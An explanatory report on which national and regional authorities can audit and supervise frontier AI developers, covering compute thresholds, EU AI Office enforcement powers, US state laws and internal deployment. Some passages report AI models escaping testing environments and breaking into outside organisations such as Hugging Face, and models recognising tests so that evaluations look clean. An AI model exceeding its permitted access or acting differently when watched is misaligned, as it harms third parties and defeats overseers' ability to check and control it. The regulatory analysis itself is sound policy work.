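# Which authorities would audit frontier AI developers: national and regional regulators and how their roles could be divided

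## What auditing a frontier developer involves

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out long tasks with little help. An independent auditor checks the company's claims about safety and security, examines how the company operates, and gives a reasoned judgement. Banks, airlines and food producers have had outside inspections for decades, but AI developers mostly have not. Developers keep the relevant evidence private and have largely chosen which tests to run and which results to publish. Legislators in the European Union and several American states have started to change that.

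Most frontier AI developers are American. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, listed 33 models that were probably large enough to fall under the EU's strictest rules for AI models. American companies had built 26 of them, Chinese companies four, the French company Mistral two and the Saudi oil company Aramco one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which built 21 of the 26 American models, are all headquartered in California. Their customers are all over the world, so a regulator in Brussels or Seoul has an interest in companies whose offices and senior staff are mostly elsewhere.

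### Training compute as a legal threshold

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the set of frontier models changes as the best models improve. That definition works for researchers, but a company needs to know before it starts training whether the law will cover it. Legislators have therefore mostly settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

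Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. American texts set the threshold ten times higher. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Heavier duties apply to a "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

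Training compute is a reasonable proxy for a model's capabilities, up to a point. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains. A developer can also work out the figure from its plans, before anyone knows what the model can do. The European rules depend on developers being able to do this. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission may designate models as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute.

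The proxy has been getting worse, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research shows that danger begins at 10^26 operations. Their best example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI thinks it was below 10^25. Much of its strength came from inference compute, the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that bases a duty on inference compute.

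Even the amount of computing used to train a model is hard to determine. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run that it restarts from an earlier checkpoint, or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Two states could answer differently and so disagree about whether the same model is a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

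A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator would then need many more staff or a higher threshold. California has made modest plans for this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

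### Audit, evaluation and supervision

People often use these three words loosely, and the differences matter for deciding who should do what.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Before some recent releases, the government-run UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Even an excellent evaluation may reveal nothing about whether the company guards the model against theft or whether its managers listen to the safety team.

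An audit is broader than an evaluation, and it ends in a judgement. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Evaluations may supply part of the evidence. An early example they give is a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. They place that review at the lowest of four levels of assurance, and wrote in January 2026 that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist.

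Supervision is continuous oversight by a public authority that can act on what it finds, whereas an auditor's work ends with a report. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion over what to do with it. His model is the bank supervisor, who doesn't need a specific breach to read a bank's internal risk assessments, interview staff at any level, look at a new product before customers see it, or require changes when something seems wrong.

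Wills warns that such broad discretion carries risks. Supervisors may become too deferential to companies that could hire them at double their salaries, or may use their powers arbitrarily, and the secrets they collect make them a target for hackers. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he therefore argues for supervision only in fields where no other kind of regulation would work, and he thinks frontier AI is one of them.

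### Seven tasks that different bodies can hold

Overseeing a developer involves seven tasks. One authority need not do them all, as the Illinois law of July 2026 shows. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. Except for the penalties, the table follows the engrossed bill, which is an earlier text than the signed Act.

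| Task | What it involves | Who does it in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Deciding what a developer must do | The legislature lists the topics; each large developer writes its own safety framework to cover them |
| Receiving reports | Taking in incident notices and risk summaries | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Gaining access | Seeing records, systems and staff that the public cannot | A private auditor |
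| Testing | Measuring what a model can do or tends to do | The developer, with any outside testers it brings in |
| Judging compliance | Deciding whether the developer met the standard | The private auditor, in a yearly report |
| Ordering changes | Making the developer fix, delay or withdraw something | The auditor may recommend improvements but cannot order them |
| Penalising | Imposing a cost for a breach | The Attorney General |

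The auditor of a frontier developer can be separate from the authority that penalizes it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed, the auditor reads the developer's unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". Only the Attorney General can act on a bad report. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

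When a private firm conducts the audit and a public official decides on penalties, the official may know less than the firm. The engrossed bill requires the developer to send the Attorney General a copy of the audit report, but lets it redact trade secrets and security details first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early blueprint for oversight, noted that every enforcement power depends on adequate information. Supervisors also need the power to act on what they learn. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that supervisors who cannot threaten punishment may be well informed but unable to prevent a disaster.

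### Why developers' own reports are not enough

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier AI framework, a written plan for managing serious risks from their models. Most of this publishing was voluntary. When California's legislators passed their law that year, they found that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

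Developers decide whether their own product is safe enough to sell while racing competitors to sell it, which is a bigger problem than uneven reporting. Brundage and colleagues describe how this pressures safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer's certification of its own aircraft. Even an honest company can miss problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a clean result may mean only that the model recognised the test. A second team using different methods might catch this.

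A useful auditor needs expertise, access, independence and legal power, and few organizations have all four. The developer has ample expertise and access but no independence. Private evaluators may have the expertise, but Brundage and colleagues observe that they depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Governments can compel access, but most struggle to hire and keep people who understand the newest models.

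Developers can grant some powers by contract, and some have, but a contract binds only those who sign it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that contracts are weakest in the most important cases, because a company facing a halt to years of work can withdraw or move the work elsewhere. The paper concludes that lasting oversight requires legislation, with compulsory reporting and sanctions.

Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the examining, while governments set minimum requirements, license or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent ones. Financial auditing works roughly this way. That precedent is encouraging but also sobering, because Enron collapsed in fraud even though private experts audited it under public rules.

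### One model or the whole company

An auditor can examine a single model or the company that made it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier regulation should focus on the company, and much of their case concerns dangers that inspecting a model would not reveal. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign state steals it. Careless hiring might let in a saboteur. Managers might quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent both. Risk can also arise when a developer runs two models together, such as a capable autonomous agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a weaker model that has that knowledge.

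Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. They watch banks at the company level because a bank can fail at any moment and make a safe product unsafe. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers, which constantly alter their systems, are more like banks. Company-level rules also avoid the need to decide how much a developer must change a model before it counts as a new one. The developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found, in whichever model, and report big decisions as it made them.

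One proposal would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. In response to the concern that companies would split up to stay below this threshold, the proposal cites banking and labour law, where courts and regulators already treat commonly controlled firms as one. A split would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

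They admit that they have no very good answer to a harder objection, which is that dangerous capabilities may spread to smaller firms. If better methods let a developer reach the frontier cheaply, their spending threshold would also miss it, just as the compute threshold they criticise would. The spending threshold would probably fail later, though, since total research spending covers far more than one training run.

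The two approaches are easy to combine. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves allow for a law that uses a model's compute to decide which companies it covers and then regulates the whole company. California's law is close to this. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but large developers' duties extend to cybersecurity, internal governance and internal deployment (the use of their own models inside the company).

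Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should examine models, governance and computing hardware together. A favourable finding about one model can be correct and still mislead, because the company may run a riskier version internally or switch on a new tool the week after the audit. Examining all three areas takes far more than a few weeks of testing through a developer's software interface. Even their second level of assurance requires months of work, interviews across departments and records of how the company allocates its computing power.

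The access an audit requires affects which authority can conduct it. Testers can examine a released model from almost any country, but an authority abroad can usually get access to staff, decision records and unreleased models only with the developer's consent or with help from the government where the developer is based.

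## What gives an authority power over a developer

A government can claim power over a developer if the company is based in its territory, if it trains or stores a model there, if people there can buy or use the model, or if the model does harm there. American authorities may have all four grounds for power over a Californian developer with European customers, while European authorities may have only one or two. Many governments with such a claim can write rules for a foreign company, but far fewer can see its records or make it obey.

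### Headquarters and training sites

A government has the most power over a company whose offices, staff and bank accounts are within reach of its courts. But frontier AI laws seldom use the location of a company's headquarters as the legal test. American federal bills use the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce", which echoes the clause of the US Constitution that lets Congress regulate trade between the states and with other countries. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that has not become law, would define a frontier developer as any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

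That wording would cover any American developer with customers across the country, and probably any foreign developer that sells to Americans. It would not cover a Chinese company that serves only China. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines an earlier federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would cover developers of advanced systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That bill requires the system itself to be for commerce, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires only that the company do business. A developer that sold its older models and kept the newest for its own staff would fall under the FRONTIER Act, but it could argue that the earlier bill did not cover the new model.

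A home government can also use laws that have nothing to do with AI safety. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) mentions an Anthropic model, based on the company's Mythos system, that was withdrawn because of US export controls and concern about its cyber capabilities. Export controls apply to what leaves a country, so a government that only receives the product has no equivalent power.

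New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covers a frontier model if at least some of its development, deployment or operation takes place in the state. Development there is enough on its own, so the law applies to a company that does some of a model's engineering in Manhattan, even if it trains the model elsewhere. The law doesn't cover a model that a company builds and uses only in California, which Kwon and Casper consider a significant limitation.

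The EU has no rule that covers general-purpose models because they were trained there. A company could train one in a French data centre, offer it only in Asia, and stay outside the part of the AI Act that covers providers of those models. The place of training is also the easiest of the four grounds to avoid, because a developer can rent computers in another country or copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) across a border.

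### Sales and harm

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, whether the provider is established in the Union or in a third country. The European Commission's *General FAQ* reads "placing on the market" broadly to include downloads, cloud services, apps, and APIs that let other companies' software call the model. An American developer with no European office is therefore covered as soon as Europeans can use its model by one of these routes. It can avoid the law by keeping its model off the Union market, but PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes that a developer whose model other companies build into their products keeps its obligations unless it explicitly excludes distribution in the Union.

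Foreign providers must also have a representative whom the regulator can reach. Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires them to appoint one established in the Union before they enter the market, as RGPD's *Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* sets out. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and keep a copy for ten years. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why, according to the text that DATUREX, a German data protection firm, publishes.

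American state laws can reach distant developers in a similar way. The RAISE Act counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a company in Texas or Beijing comes under the Act if New Yorkers can use its model. California's definition of a frontier developer does not mention location, so a company in Hangzhou could meet it, though a Californian court would require some connection with the state before ruling against a foreign company.

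Harm can give an authority a claim over a company that sells nothing in its territory. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. A legal nonprofit has since sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

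The AI Act also has a limited provision of this kind, which covers providers in third countries when people in the Union use the output of their AI systems, even if the systems run abroad. Liability law is less certain. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher in Brussels, said that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asked whether an AI developer should be allowed to rely on its good intentions, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the accident.

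Jurisdiction based on harm may reach many developers, but it is a poor basis for auditing because an authority with no other connection to a company has nothing to inspect until something has gone wrong.

### Making rules, getting evidence and enforcing orders

Lawyers distinguish three powers that people often confuse in political debate. Rule-making power lets a state declare that its law applies to a company. Investigative power lets the state obtain documents, testimony and access to systems. Enforcement power lets it make the company pay money, or change or stop what it is doing.

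The EU claims all three. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It also reserves the right to interview company staff (AP, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). But its officials cannot search an office in San Francisco themselves. If the company refuses to cooperate, they need help from American authorities or a penalty that makes refusal expensive. The AI Act provides such a penalty by letting the Commission fine a company for refusing an information request, regardless of the company's other conduct (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's ability to get evidence from abroad therefore depends on its ability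 to enforce a fine.

Before August 2026, the European Commission needed a developer's consent to examine its models. In April, the US company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities. In May, European officials were still pressing for access to Mythos, while OpenAI was reportedly offering them access to a new model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By September, after months of waiting, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The powers the Commission gained in August may have hastened Anthropic's decision to grant access, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

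### What a host authority can threaten

The European Commission can fine a developer that has customers in Europe but no property there up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It may have trouble collecting the fine, however, because courts in one country are usually reluctant to collect another country's penalties. The developer's main reason to pay is to keep selling in Europe.

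The host authority's power over a developer therefore comes from controlling access to its market. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that this was one of the strongest tools in the AI Act, but that a provider could get round it by announcing that it had shut down the offending model and moved its customers to another. An order against one model may then change little about how the company works.

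The threat of losing access to a market depends on how much that market is worth to the developer. Losing the whole EU would hurt any large developer, but losing a small country might cost less than complying with its rules. Even the EU faces political pressure over enforcement. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

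A host authority can also put pressure on a developer's local customers. It could forbid banks and hospitals from using a model whose developer had refused an audit, or require them to obtain certain documents before buying. It can enforce these rules without foreign help because the customers' premises and licences are within its jurisdiction, and the developer may choose to answer questions rather than lose their business.

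An authority has less power over a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can obey an order to withdraw it by cutting off users in that country. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can take down its own copy but cannot retrieve theirs. Local companies can keep running and modifying the model without paying for it. A ban may therefore cost the developer little revenue, and a fine based on turnover is a weaker threat to a company that gives its main product away.

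The AI Act exempts some providers of free, open-source models from appointing a representative and from keeping technical documentation for the authorities. The Commission's FAQ says the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open models still have all the duties. If one ignored them, the Commission could do little except act against the European businesses that host or use the model. AP named DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, among the companies the AI Office would monitor.

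### Developer states and deployer states

*Global AI Governance* (Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer) distinguishes developer states, where companies build general-purpose models, from deployer states, where businesses adapt those models for their own products. The United States and China are the main developer states and are also deployer states. Most other countries are only deployer states.

A developer state that passes the necessary laws can demand nearly everything an audit requires and order a company to stop training. A deployer state can make similar demands of its own businesses, but it can usually only set conditions the developer must meet to sell there.

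Hacker and colleagues think deployer states have more power than this suggests. Adapting a model costs far less than training one, so they expect a market with many small and medium-sized firms instead of a few very large ones. A regulator can sanction such firms without help from abroad. Competitors that obey the rules have a reason to report those that don't, and private lawsuits can add to official enforcement. Deployers also want stricter rules for developers, because they would get safer products and share the liability with developers.

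This argument depends on the market staying competitive, as Hacker and colleagues acknowledge by urging states to prevent concentration. It also applies only to risks that a local business can control. A hospital can check how a model handles its patients' records, but not whether the developer protects the model's weights or what the developer is testing in private. Deployer states need to influence the developer to address those risks, but Hacker and colleagues observe that only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules abroad. They suggest that other states form coalitions and work through international standards bodies, where each country's national body usually has one vote. Countries could also combine their purchases of AI systems to gain bargaining power.

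### Models that stay inside the company

A host authority loses most of its leverage when a developer uses a model only internally, because there is no product to withdraw and there are no customers to put pressure on. Developers ordinarily use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI staff, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems than the versions on sale.

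Kwon and Casper point out a circular problem: a regulator often cannot demand facts about an internal model until it has shown that the law applies, but it needs those facts to show this. They include how much compute the developer used, what the model can do and how staff use it. Regulators can learn about a released model from users, researchers and journalists, but they may have no such evidence about an internal one until there is an accident.

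The summer's incidents made this a practical dispute in Europe. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the cases raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," in remarks that Bot Mutiny relayed from the Euronews report. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service.

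A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that this changes when a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face, the AI platform that the OpenAI agent broke into, operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU.

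Both sides can find support in the Act. The table lists the main passages, including two recitals. Recitals are explanatory statements at the start of an EU law that guide its interpretation but cannot override its articles.

| Passage | Support for leaving the model out | Support for bringing it in |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | General-purpose models come under the Act through "placing on the market"; "putting into service" applies only to AI systems | A company's own use of an AI system in the Union can count as putting it into service |
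| Recital 97 | Model duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights | A model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service |
| Article 2(8) | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or goes into service | Testing in real-world conditions falls outside this exclusion |
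| Article 2(6) and Recital 25 | The Act does not apply to models and systems made and used solely for scientific research and development | Product-oriented research gets no such exemption once the system is in service |

The case for covering internal deployment is fairly strong. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that a model is of little use to staff until the company connects it to tools and data, which makes it part of an AI system. Under Recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market when staff start using that system. Kwon and Casper also find this argument plausible.

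Pistillo also reads the scientific exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation. That law gives special treatment to research done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats product development separately. By the same reasoning, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but one that helps build the company's next product would not. He admits that scale is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but plainly scientific.

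His argument still applies only if the company uses the system in the European Union, has staff there who use it, or sends its output there. A Californian developer that kept a model and all its output within California would appear to fall outside every version of the argument.

This also doesn't help much with a model that escapes before staff start using it, because Pistillo himself reads Article 2(8) as excluding testing before internal deployment. The Commission's best textual argument is probably the exception to that exclusion for testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial among real users than an accident in a test the company meant to contain. If the developer has never offered the model in Europe, Scannell's reading fits the text better.

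The Commission has a stronger case when the developer later sells the model in Europe. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks begins with a model's main training run and lasts until its retirement. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, under which developers report serious incidents throughout a model's life. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report on a separate testing incident in May. So the Commission apparently already believes that at least some testing accidents fall under its rules.

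The Commission's published guidance does not settle the matter. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation of how duties apply during development, although the Commission had said the AI Office would clarify this. The guidance is also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even if the Court sided with the Commission, European officials might receive little information about a model that was never placed on the market. Kwon and Casper note that the Code requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

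California and New York both require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. "Extensive" internal use also triggers a review of the company's risk assessments, but neither state defines the term. New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Its regulator will therefore know which companies to ask about their internal models, but the register won't list the models. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let federal officials demand code, training data and weights, but its ban on non-compliant deployment covers only systems that leave the developer's custody.

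## The European Union's central supervisor

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, holds most of the EU's power over frontier developers. It alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models across all 27 member states. National authorities supervise most AI systems, the finished products that people use. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this division a hybrid enforcement model.

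### How the AI Act divides the work

If a Spanish company builds a recruitment tool on one of OpenAI's models, a Spanish authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If OpenAI builds the product itself, as with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises both the model and the product.

Article 75 of the AI Act sets this boundary. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council widened the Office's remit through an "omnibus" law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the main duties on high-risk AI systems. Under the amended text, set out in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office has exclusive competence over a system if its developer, or another company in the same corporate group, built the underlying model. It also has exclusive competence over systems inside the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under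 the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

| What needs supervising | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system from the same company or group as its model, such as a developer's own chatbot | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| A system inside a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system that one company builds on another's model | National authority |
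| A system that the EU's own institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The exceptions mostly concern fields that already have a specialist regulator. National authorities still supervise a developer's own systems if these relate to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, or if they help run critical infrastructure or the courts. They also supervise certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. A business that only uses a system the Office supervises stays under national supervision, unless it belongs to the developer's group. For example, if a Dutch employer uses ChatGPT for something the Act prohibits, a Dutch authority deals with the employer.

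National authorities must assist the Office with inspections on their territory, and the Office must notify them before it withdraws a system from their market. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, but it may decline if it gives reasons. If, for example, the Spanish authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk recruitment tool because OpenAI will not explain the model, it can ask the Office to obtain the information. The Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

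The amendments also gave the Office a role closer to product certification. It is now responsible for the outside assessments that some high-risk systems within its remit need before they go on sale. The Commission must hand the testing to notified bodies, which member states designate to check products against EU law. The developer pays these bodies directly.

### Why the drafters centralised supervision

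Under the Act's original recital 161, which Springlex reproduces, supervision should take place at Union level "to avoid overlapping competences" when one company provides both a model and the system built on it. Otherwise, 27 national authorities could each investigate a chatbot while the Office investigated its underlying model, and they could all ask the same engineers for much the same evidence.

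The European Parliament and Council gave similar reasons for going further in 2026, citing coherence and the reach of these systems. They argued that the Commission already supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, so it should also examine the AI features inside them. The two roles are not fully merged, because officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

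There were also practical reasons for a central supervisor. According to the omnibus law's opening recitals, member states were late in setting up their own authorities, and in August 2026 the Commission was still urging governments to designate them properly and give them enough resources. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a central enforcer also avoids the fragmentation that slowed data protection cases. The shortage of experts is probably an even more important reason. The EU has had trouble assembling one team that can examine a frontier model, and 27 such teams would compete for the same few people.

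A drawback of centralisation is that no national regulator can take over a case about a model if the Office is slow, understaffed or under political pressure.

### From a warning to a fine

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the articles after it set out the procedure. A case can begin with the Office's own monitoring or with a complaint. Article 89 gives downstream providers (businesses that build products on someone else's model) the right to complain. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

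The most authoritative warning would come from the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The panel can request information and send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Office decides how to respond.

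Its usual next step is a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. The Commission can start with a "simple" request and, if the company doesn't answer, send a second one that exposes it to a fine for not answering. Sources disagree on the maximum fine. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover for refusing information or access. A legal analysis on Mondaq traces the 1% figure to Article 99, which concerns AI systems, and finds that model providers who ignore a request face fines under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's reading fits the Act, which has no lower tier of fines for model providers.

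If the documents are not enough, or if the panel has raised an alarm, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details in July 2026. The Office's testers may demand the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what they did, because a developer that can see the test questions could train its next model on them.

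The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider any contract an expert has had with the developer or a competitor over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. This safeguard is sensible, but it could count against many qualified experts, because developers have been the main clients of people who know how to test frontier models.

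If the Office finds a breach or a serious risk, Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or in the worst cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

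Article 94 gives developers procedural rights, which the July regulation spells out for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the Commission's file, under rules that protect other firms' secrets. Developers cannot use this procedure to delay supervision, because the Commission can request information, run an evaluation and require changes before it opens formal proceedings. It can also keep a model off the market temporarily if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and has initial evidence of a breach.

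The last step is a fine, capped at 3%. Christoph calculates that the maximum would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The DSA allows fines of up to 6%.

Two gaps limit these powers. Models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes. Frontier developers replace their models so often that the delay mostly protects older products. The second gap is that the Office's listed powers over models don't include inspecting premises, although the omnibus law lets it inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system. A developer's chatbot counts as a system, so a case about the chatbot might let officials inspect the company's European offices when a case about the model alone would not.

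### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed all of it. According to Soares, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has signed none of it.

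A company that declines to sign has the same legal duties as one that signs, but it must show by other means that it meets them. According to the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta, which declined to sign, can therefore choose its own methods but can expect closer questioning.

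The Code doesn't protect a signatory from being found in breach. In EU product law, a manufacturer that follows an official harmonised standard usually gets a "presumption of conformity", so the regulator has to show that the product doesn't comply. According to the omnibus law's recitals, the Code grants no such presumption. The same law removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act, on the ground that a text with such limited effect did not need one.

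The Code still matters for auditing because it contains the explicit commitment to use independent outside testers, with exceptions. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, but does not explicitly require them to use outsiders. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, nevertheless told reporters in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Office can start from the Code's commitment when dealing with OpenAI or Anthropic, which signed it, but if Meta tested everything in-house, the Office would have to argue that Article 55 implies external testing.

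### From August to December 2026

Before its powers began, the Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It planned to keep these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and to use formal powers when dialogue was not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mondaq probably took its date from her LinkedIn post about them, which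 appeared on the weekend of 29 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have published the date itself.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. Most of the letters seem to have concerned copyright. Euractiv reports that the Office asked more than 30 firms how they comply with EU copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

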